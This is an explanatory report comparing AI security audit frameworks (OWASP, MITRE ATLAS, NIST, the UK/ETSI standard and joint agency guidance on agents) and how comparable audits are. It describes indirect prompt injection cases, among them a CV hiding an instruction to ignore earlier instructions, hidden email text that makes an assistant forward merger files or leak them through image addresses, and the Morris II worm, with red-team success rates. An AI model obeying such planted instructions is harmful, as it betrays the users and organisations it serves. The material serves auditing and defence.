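# Comparing AI security audit frameworks: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST, national guidance and commercial schemes

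## What is an AI security audit, and what is a framework for?

An AI security audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated security criteria and ends in a report or a certificate. A framework is any published set of categories, requirements or test methods that an auditor bases the examination on. Frameworks come from volunteer communities such as OWASP, the research non-profit MITRE, the US standards institute NIST, other national agencies, standards organisations and companies that sell security products.

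Auditors can often choose among these frameworks or combine them. A hospital deciding between two AI products, each with a clean audit report, therefore cannot assume that the two auditors examined the same things, counted in the same way or required the same result. Whether the hospital can compare the reports depends on what the auditors did, which depends on what they were looking for.

### The attacks

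Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads for a task. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application.

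David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 for security professionals who thought prompt injection was a variant of SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a well-built query keeps them apart. A language model doesn't make this distinction, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. An auditor should therefore expect a system that uses a language model to be vulnerable, and it is more useful to ask how often the attack works and what the attacker gains.

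NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the other common terms. Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on what a model will output. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to make the finished model misbehave. Vassilev said in a 2025 talk that about 0.001% of the training data can be enough. Model extraction is an attack that recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters.

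An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. Prompt injection is more dangerous in agents because an attacker who steers the model can also use its tools. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, call such attacks agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes their attempts to measure it.

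### From scope to report

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging how far it fulfils a set of criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the guidelines for audits of organisations, but the steps also fit a technical test, such as a test of a company's AI agent that reads customers' mail, looks up their orders and sends replies.

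The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, which for an AI system covers the model version, the tools and data it can reach, and the time period. A narrow scope can make an audit nearly worthless. For example, testing only the language model in a chat window doesn't show what happens when a hostile email reaches the agent while it has access to the order database. A framework can help set the scope by listing the places where attackers get in. The auditor also needs a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what access and means they have, and what they are trying to achieve.

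The auditor then needs criteria, which are the requirements to compare the evidence against. ISO allows these to come from a standard, the law or the organisation's own policies. Frameworks matter most as a source of criteria, which are also what auditors of AI systems most lack. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) reports that the organisers of a public test of a language model at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference found no standard definition of a flaw in a model. They instead counted significant departures from the model card, the developer's own description of how the model should behave, as flaws.

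An auditor can gather evidence by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, or running tests. NIST uses these three methods in its procedures for assessing ordinary information-security controls, and each has levels of depth and coverage that start with a basic look at a representative sample. The customer sets both levels, according to a companion NIST publication, so two auditors can follow the same procedure and do very different amounts of work.

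The auditor next turns evidence into findings. Each finding records whether the system or organisation meets a criterion, and the auditor weighs all the findings together to reach a conclusion. Some frameworks supply a rule for this, and many leave it to judgement. In a technical test, a judge must also decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model.

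The audit ends with a report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it should state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. They write about developers of the most capable models, but one of their warnings also applies to the mail agent. A conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users keep changing. They therefore recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met.

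### What a framework supplies

Frameworks differ in which of these steps they help with.

| Kind of framework | What the auditor gets | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of attack | Names and definitions for attacks and weaknesses | Whether this system has the weakness, and how much of it is tolerable |
| Records of attacker behaviour | Steps that attackers have taken, as material for a threat model | Which of them matter for this system |
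| Lists of controls | Safeguards that the organisation should have | How closely to check them, and whether they stop an attack |
| Test methods | Attacks to run, a setting to run them in, a way of counting | What result is good enough |
| Scoring rules | A way to turn findings into a severity or a grade | Whether the evidence behind the findings is any good |

The NIST taxonomy belongs in the first row. Vassilev and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends too much on the application. An auditor can therefore use their categories to label a finding, but not to pass or fail a system. A document can supply several things, and this one also describes mitigations.

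CAISI's hijacking tests are an example of the fourth kind and show why the fifth is needed. The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework that simulates four workplaces. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. On one set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average weighs them equally, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. A scoring rule would have to quantify how much worse some tasks are than others.

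### Four activities under one name

Companies sell, or carry out internally, at least four different things called audits. One is a review of the management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage security. The reviewer checks whether the mail agent's owner has a procedure for assessing new tools and follows it. The owner can do well in this review even if any hostile email can hijack the agent, though hopefully the procedure makes this less likely.

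In an attestation, an auditor signs an opinion on claims that an organisation has made about its controls. A familiar example is the SOC 2 report, which many software buyers request from their suppliers. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. Attestation is closer to verification, so its usefulness depends heavily on which claims the organisation chose to make.

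Technical testing examines the system itself. Its best-known form is red teaming, where testers attack as an adversary would. Among people who work on AI, the term mostly means prompting a language model until it misbehaves, as CSET found at DEF CON, while to people from cybersecurity it means breaking into networks and software. The two require different skills, and neither can replace the other. Either can prove that a weakness exists, but not that a system has none, which is why CSET, in a 2025 follow-up, called red-teaming results a snapshot under specific conditions and warned against treating them as an assurance. Results also depend heavily on the attackers' skill. Against an agent built on an October 2024 Claude model, the strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model,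 and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

The fourth activity is self-assessment, in which the organisation checks itself. NIST accepts this as one way of using its procedures, alongside independent and government-sponsored assessment, and ISO's guidelines cover internal audits. Self-assessment is cheap, and the assessors know the system well. Outsiders have obvious reason to discount the results, though an outside auditor whom the company selects and pays also faces some pressure.

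The question of how much the auditor takes on trust applies to all four. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible.

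### Why the tests are hard to repeat

A tester who finds an ordinary software flaw can normally write down the steps, and a second tester who follows them on the same version will see the same failure. Nair (2026), in *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*, contrasts deterministic traditional systems with probabilistic AI. The contrast is right about language models, although some ordinary bugs also vary between runs because they depend on timing. A model usually draws each token at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and compliance a minute later. Settings meant to remove the randomness do not always do so. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes the remaining differences to floating-point arithmetic, hardware and server conditions during the run.

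With agents, the differences accumulate. If a run contains *L* random decisions, and each has a probability of at most *κ* of coming out the same way twice, then two runs agree on every decision with a probability of at most *κ*^*L* (*Agentic Security*, 2026). For *κ* = 0.99 and 200 decisions, this is about 13%. Two runs that take different routes can still reach the same findings, but often they do not. The bound comes from work on tools that use a language model to look for flaws. Two customers of such a tool scanned unchanged code again with the same model version and received a different number of findings. The variation can therefore come from the auditor's tool as well as from the system being tested.

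Even a perfectly repeatable result may depend on an arbitrary setting. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran a benchmark of 400 attack cases on seven agents. Every rerun gave identical results when they fixed the hash seed, an internal number of the Python programming language, but changing it flipped the verdict on one agent in 59 of the 400 cases. The seed has nothing to do with security, but it determined the order in which the agent saw its tools. Across the seven agents, a new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, yet the overall success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An audit's headline figure can therefore look steady even though the list of successful attacks, which the company will use to decide what to repair, changes from one seed to another.

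One remedy is to ask for more than a single success. The DEF CON organisers made participants show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output.

### Four levels of comparability

In the 2018 edition of its auditing guidelines, ISO stated that auditors working independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. For AI security, it helps to split this goal into four levels, each harder to reach than the last.

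Taxonomies help different reports use the same terms to mean the same things, which is useful but limited. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models, so a report that recorded only "vulnerable to indirect prompt injection" would be the same for all 13.

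Shared coverage means that both auditors examined the same parts of comparable systems, against the same classes of attack and the same threat model. Shared measurement means that their numbers estimate the same quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of attack goals that a test judged to have been achieved. The quantities behind the rates must be comparable, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. Audits of controls can fail it when they differ in depth of checking, since one auditor may read a policy while another tests whether it works.

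A pass from one auditor means the same as a pass from another only if both used the same passing threshold, relied on equally strong evidence, and covered the same period.

Suppose that two auditors test the mail agent from earlier. They use the same definition of indirect prompt injection, plant their attacks in the same kind of email and pursue the same 100 attack goals, so their reports share terms and coverage. The first auditor tries each goal once and reports a success rate of 10%. The second tries each goal ten times, counts it as achieved if any attempt works, and reports 65%. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, even though the agent is equally secure in both tests.

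Readers can't accurately calculate an attack's success rate over repeated attempts from its average rate on a single attempt, because some tasks are much harder than others. When CAISI repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have risen to almost 100%. Readers would need the results for each task, which reports seldom include.

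Suppose the second auditor also counts single attempts and gets the same 10% rate as the first. If the first auditor had agreed with the company on a limit of 15% and the second on a limit of 5%, the agent would pass the first audit and fail the second.

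## What do OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy each describe?

Three free, public frameworks provide terms that auditors can share across their reports. OWASP ranks ten risks, MITRE ATLAS catalogues the steps attackers take, and the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. Because the frameworks describe different things, one successful attack can take up one line in an audit report or four, depending on which framework the auditor uses.

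### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project has kept a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) since 2023. The third version came out in early August 2026. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and recommends mitigations. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from the security-testing company Citadelo.

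| Identifier | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Personal data, trade secrets or credentials leak | 2 |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs | 6 |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | 3 |
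| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker tampers with training data or with documents the model retrieves | 4 |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests overload the service or run up its computing bill | 10 |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | People or software act on a plausible false answer | 9 |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions meant to stay hidden | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) |
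| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search layer that fetches documents for the model leaks or corrupts them | 8 |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Only the first two entries kept their rank, so the year in the identifier matters. LLM03 meant Supply Chain in the 2025 edition and now means Excessive Agency. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found on 12 August that the list's landing page still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new edition was already available elsewhere on OWASP's website.

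The ten risks overlap. Eric describes a figure in the document that arranges them in three rings, with ways into the system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle ring and impacts at the centre. Excessive Agency is an amplifier because it can let a successful injection cause a wrong action, not only a wrong sentence. One attack can therefore involve several of the risks, and the auditor has to decide whether to record it as one finding or several.

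The document's main advice is to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do much harm, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool. This fits David C's view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This approach may also make audits easier to repeat. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. Two auditors checking which files a fooled agent could open should get the same answer, but they may get different results when they test how often they can fool it.

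### How OWASP ranked them

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read these records and that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and they did not want one noisy year of data to override that consensus.

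The project can't simply have taken a weighted average of each risk's ranks in the vote and the incident record. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote and the record fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that means it came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would top the list, ahead of prompt injection. The project must have weighted something more detailed than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or adjusted the result afterwards, so the list can't be recalculated from the ranks and the 75/25 split alone.

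The result also depends on who votes. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing to the new edition. The same announcement names four sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI, and such sponsors often sell protection against the risks on the list. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers of his column on the list to keep both roles in mind. This does not show that commercial interests skewed the vote, but it is a good reason to check the vote against something other than opinion.

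### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the record. It finished seventh. Prompt injection ranked high in the vote but low in the record. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). If so, the low count reflects defensive effort, and the risk would return if that effort stopped.

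This is plausible, because a failed attack usually leaves nothing to report, but it is hard to reconcile with how well prompt injection works in tests. In CAISI's contest, attackers hijacked agents built on all 13 models. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than the models are learning to detect them. If defences are keeping the number of incidents down, they are more likely to be safeguards around the model that limit what it can do once hijacked. These safeguards should also prevent incidents of excessive agency, yet the record supports the vote's ranking of that risk as serious. Perhaps only the most careful companies have such safeguards, but then injection incidents should still be turning up at the others.

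The way databases label incidents may explain at least part of the low count. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant leak a file, the incident could reasonably be labelled prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or excessive agency. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) examined the AI Incident Database, a large public collection of harms involving AI. Its core fields cover the deployer, the system and the people harmed, but none is specifically for the method of attack. Contributors can add such details in optional fields, but they do so inconsistently, so a record may describe the leak and omit the hidden text that caused it. Some of these cases could be among the 1,075 incidents that OWASP's classifiers couldn't sort.

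Vulnerability databases are designed for flaws in particular products, which the maker can fix and announce. All language models are susceptible to hidden instructions, and these databases are poorly suited to recording such a shared weakness unless someone reports it separately for each product.

Without data on attempted attacks or on how well each victim had defended itself, OWASP could also use the defence effect to explain any low count. Companies work hard to protect sensitive information too, yet the risk of disclosing it ranks high in both the vote and the record. A proper test would compare organisations with strong and weak defences that face similar numbers of attacks. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended ones should have more incidents. Until someone does this, the low count is weak evidence about the danger in either direction, and CAISI's tests are a better reason to take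 prompt injection seriously.

The high count for misinformation also needs careful reading, because a database of harms includes cases in which a model was simply wrong. Adding one to the sources therefore raises the count for failures without an attacker. The ranking used the number of incidents, not their cost, so it doesn't support the conclusion in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security tool vendor Mend.io, that the most expensive failures have no attacker. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, was more modest, telling ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm.

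An auditor whose scope is limited to attackers has to decide how much of LLM07:2026 to cover. The audit should clearly include false answers that an attacker planted, but it may not need to include those the model generated without an attacker's involvement, even if they cause more damage.

### When the model acts

OWASP keeps a second list for agents. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, whereas the agentic list treats it as an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and sets off events in other systems. Its entries are:

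- ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack
- ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation
- ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse
- ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
- ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution
- ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning
- ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
- ASI08: Cascading Failures
- ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
- ASI10: Rogue Agents

The boundary between the lists is unclear. Excessive Agency applies only to models that can take actions, yet it is on the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the other list. Mend.io suggests choosing by what the component can do, including whether it can call tools, whether it carries anything over between sessions, and what it can write to. By this test, an agent that looks up customers' orders and answers their mail needs both lists. An auditor who uses only the LLM list can still record that the agent has too many permissions, but would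 have no obvious entry for one agent deceiving another.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the high rank of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a lot of freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. However, the entry covers agency beyond what the job requires, so his objection mostly applies to systems whose job includes self-repair. It does raise a practical difficulty, because an auditor can't call an agent's permissions excessive until somebody has specified what the agent is for.

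The two OWASP lists don't cover systems that use no language model, such as a fraud detector or an image classifier built without one. Their rankings also describe the field as a whole, so Supply Chain may be the most serious risk for a company that downloads its models from unknown sources, wherever OWASP ranks it. Neither list describes the order in which attackers do things, which MITRE ATLAS does.

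### MITRE ATLAS: what attackers do

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer networks. The basic unit of ATLAS is the technique, one way of achieving something during an attack. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, running commands or taking data out. Some techniques have sub-techniques, such as direct and indirect injection under prompt injection.

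ATLAS case studies show how techniques are combined in an attack. One covers Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024 to attack AI email assistants. They wrote an email that made an assistant leak personal data and copy the malicious text into its replies, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. ATLAS breaks such an attack into steps and links each step to a technique. An auditor can go through these steps and ask where the client's system would have stopped the attack.

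MITRE accepts outside contributions to ATLAS, and the entries draw on documented attacks. It labels some case studies as incidents and others as exercises, in which researchers or red teamers attacked a system to see whether they could. In late 2025, it also began to label techniques by maturity. "Feasible" means that an attack has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means that someone has used it in a real attack. An auditor with little time could start with the realized techniques, though a new kind of product may have none because few people use it yet.

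ATLAS changes more often than the OWASP lists. In October 2025, MITRE added techniques for attacking AI agents, which it developed with the security company Zenity. The November release contained 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies. Unless an audit report gives the ATLAS version, readers can't tell whether the auditor considered the agent techniques.

Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS better suited to daily operations than general guidance on good practice, because security teams can add it directly to the threat intelligence they already collect. In an audit, ATLAS is mainly useful for the threat model. If a client doubts that anyone would hide instructions in an email, the auditor can cite a real case from ATLAS.

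The documented attacks that ATLAS relies on can give a skewed picture, because companies often keep attacks to themselves and researchers like to study systems they can easily get hold of. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database in which convolutional neural networks, a type of model used mainly for images, were among the most frequent targets. This may reflect what researchers had been studying more than what attackers now prefer. ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques by how common or harmful they are, so the number of techniques an auditor tested is a poor measure of how much of the danger the audit covered. ATLAS also doesn't easily accommodate a model that misleads its users without any attacker's help.

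### NIST's classes of attack

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2, came out in March 2025 and replaced a January 2024 edition. Its authors work at NIST, in universities, in industry and at the UK AI Security Institute. They drew their classes largely from the research literature, so the taxonomy can include attacks that no criminal has ever tried. They did not vote on which attacks matter most.

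The NIST taxonomy first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter that labels messages, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal and what the attacker can control. For predictive systems, it also classifies them by how much the attacker knows about the system.

The NIST taxonomy distinguishes three attacker goals for both predictive and generative AI systems. Attacks on availability make a system slow or useless, attacks on integrity make it produce wrong results, and attacks on privacy extract information about the model, its training data or its users. The taxonomy adds a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse, which includes jailbreaking a chatbot to obtain instructions for a crime.

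An attacker may be able to alter the training data or the model itself, or may only be able to send the model queries. Indirect prompt injection depends on what the NIST taxonomy calls resource control, the ability to change material that a generative model will read while it is working. For example, anyone who can email the user of an AI mail assistant has this ability.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they see only the model's outputs. Grey-box covers the cases in between.

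When a spammer keeps rewording a message until it gets past a filter, the NIST taxonomy calls the attack evasion. The spammer is attacking a predictive system during use, aims to violate its integrity, controls the input, and has black-box knowledge of the filter. If the spammer instead slips mislabelled messages into the filter's training data, the goal is the same, but the attack counts as poisoning because it happens earlier and requires a different kind of access. The two attacks call for different tests, since an auditor who only sends messages to the finished filter might never discover the poisoning.

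These distinctions also help readers compare threat models. Two auditors may both report testing evasion, but if one had the model's parameters and the other saw only its answers, they tested against very different attackers.

Each class in the NIST taxonomy has an identifier that starts with NISTAML. The first two digits give the attacker's goal (01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy and 04 for misuse), except for 05, which marks supply chain attacks. The identifier can be misleading because a class may fall under several goals. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.015, but the taxonomy lists it under integrity and privacy as well as availability. An auditor who wants to record the goal should therefore write it out instead of relying on the identifier.

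The taxonomy doesn't cover how common an attack is or which steps usually come before and after it. It has only a short section on agents, and it appeared seven months before MITRE added its agent techniques. Ordinary security failures, such as a stolen administrator password, are mostly outside its scope, even when the password gives access to an AI system. NIST covers managing risk and choosing controls in other publications.

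### One attack in three vocabularies

An employee has an email assistant that can read mail, search the company's files and send messages. An attacker emails the employee instructions, hidden as white text on a white background, for the assistant to find the files about a planned merger and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text, finds the files and sends them without asking.

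The table shows how an auditor could record this. The ATLAS identifiers are those of the November 2025 release.

| Framework | Entry | Part of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | The assistant obeys the hidden text |
| | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | It can send files without approval |
| | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | An outsider receives the files |
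| OWASP agentic list | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The attacker's task replaces the employee's |
| | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The search and mail tools work for the attacker |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0065 LLM Prompt Crafting | The attacker writes the instructions |
| | AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The assistant reads and follows them |
| | AML.T0085.001 Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | It collects the files |
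| | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | It sends them out |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection | The attacker gets in through a message |
| | NISTAML.039 Compromising connected resources | The assistant's access to files and mail does the damage |

The OWASP entries lead most directly to fixes. In a similar example from Citadelo, a tool for summarising email can also send it. The tool only needs to read email, so the company should remove the sending function or at least make the user confirm each message. OWASP also recommends running tools with the user's own permissions, which is sensible in general but wouldn't have protected the merger files if the employee was entitled to see them.

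ATLAS lists the steps of the attack in order, and the company could catch the attack at any of them. It could scan incoming mail for hidden text, notice an unusual search through its files, or block attachments to unknown addresses. Testing only whether the assistant obeyed the hidden text would cover one of the four steps.

In NIST's terms, this is an attack on the privacy of a generative system during use, by someone with resource control. The attacker didn't need to access the training data or know which model the company was using. An auditor can reproduce these conditions by sending an email from outside the company, but not by typing the instructions into the chat window.

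If the company removes the assistant's ability to send mail, the attacker may still be able to extract confidential details. Some mail programs load images automatically, so the hidden text could tell the assistant to put those details into the web address of an image in its summary. When the program tries to load the image, it sends the address, including the details, to the attacker's server. OWASP covers this under LLM10:2026, Improper Output Handling, which, as Invicti notes, now explicitly includes programs that fetch outside material automatically. In ATLAS, the last step changes to AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering. The NIST class for how the attack gets in is still NISTAML.015, so an auditor who recorded only that class would describe the assistant the same way before and after the repair.

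## What do national agencies ask for, and can a system be audited against it?

An auditor can use the OWASP, MITRE and NIST vocabularies to describe how the merger files leaked, but not to decide whether the company should have prevented the leak. Government agencies publish guidance on what organisations should do. A sentence from that guidance works as an audit criterion if two auditors applying it to the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

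Statements in government documents fall roughly into three kinds. A principle states a result without saying what counts as reaching it. A recommendation describes something an organisation can decline to do without failing. A checkable requirement names an action or condition that an auditor can confirm from evidence. The verb doesn't reliably show which kind a statement is, because a sentence with "shall" can be too vague to check and one with "should" can be precise.

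### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, each divided into numbered provisions. In these provisions, "shall" marks a requirement for organisations that adopt the code, and "should" marks a recommendation.

The government submitted the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which published a version as a technical specification in April 2025. In December it became a European standard, EN 304 223, under the title *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its wording is almost the same as the UK code's. On the code's landing page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the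 government promised to align its text with ETSI's, but the page lists no update since January 2025. An audit report should therefore name the text the auditor used.

The standard contains 72 provisions. In 49 of them at least one sentence uses "shall", and the other 23 only recommend.

| Wording in EN 304 223 | Force | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" | Requirement | Yes, since the developer has either released them or not |
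| "publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy" | Requirement | Yes on whether the policy exists, perhaps not on whether it is clear |
| Permissions "only provided as required for functionality" | Requirement | Only if someone has written down what the system is for |
| "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" | Requirement | No, because the standard sets no attacks and no success rate |
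| "should use independent security testers" | Recommendation | Usually, but an organisation that uses none has not failed |
| Monitor infrastructure "according to risk appetite" | Recommendation | No, because each organisation has its own appetite |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Anyone who downloads a model can recalculate it to see whether the file has been altered, so the first row is very easy to check. The fourth row matters far more to a buyer, but two auditors could apply it to the agent that reads customers' mail and reach opposite results without either misreading the standard. No model in CAISI's contest withstood every attack, so a strict auditor could fail every such agent, while a lenient one could pass any agent with reasonable defences.

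The provisions on testing have the same weakness. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, and operators must test it before they deploy it. But the provisions only recommend independent testers and set no minimum number of attacks, so a company could apparently comply by having its own staff try ten prompts in a chat window. Another provision lets operators weigh the cost of controls and their own tolerance for risk. That is a normal way to manage security, but it means two companies can run the same agent with different protection and both conform.

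Organisations that responded to the UK's consultation asked for more guidance on implementing the code. The government commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's LLM list. ETSI has been writing TS 104 216, a document on how to assess conformity with the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the UK technology trade association techUK. The consistency of ETSI audits will depend heavily on that document.

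### Six agencies on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on AI agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), contains more than 100 recommended practices and no requirements.

Some of these practices are easier to check than most of the ETSI standard. The agencies recommend that organisations "isolate agents into enclaves with no write access to logs", which an auditor can test by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change a log. The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, which an auditor can test by presenting an unregistered key. Like other permission checks, both tests should give the same result every time.

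In one scenario in the guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity, so an auditor who read only the logs might find nothing wrong. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request. To test whether a system does this, an auditor could withdraw one of the agent's permissions while it is running and see whether its next attempt to use that permission fails.

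Other practices are much harder to audit. "LLM agents should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions" describes something that happens inside a model. An auditor would have to attack the agent and count how many attacks succeed, with no guidance on how many are too many. The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The mail agent sees customers' names, addresses and orders, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether that is sensitive.

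The agencies write that evaluation results can change with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to start with low-risk tasks and to prefer deployments they can reverse.

The agencies are less fair to the public taxonomies. They recommend OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 LLM list focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. When the guidance was published, ATLAS already included agent techniques and OWASP already had an agentic list, which the guidance includes under further reading.

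### NIST's outcomes

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers much more than security. It lists 72 desired outcomes under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The outcome closest to a security audit is MEASURE 2.7, under which a system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". Two auditors would probably agree on whether the documents exist, but a report showing that every attack had succeeded would also satisfy this wording. The manage function covers what to do about bad results, but NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, which would leave MEASURE 2.7 unchanged.

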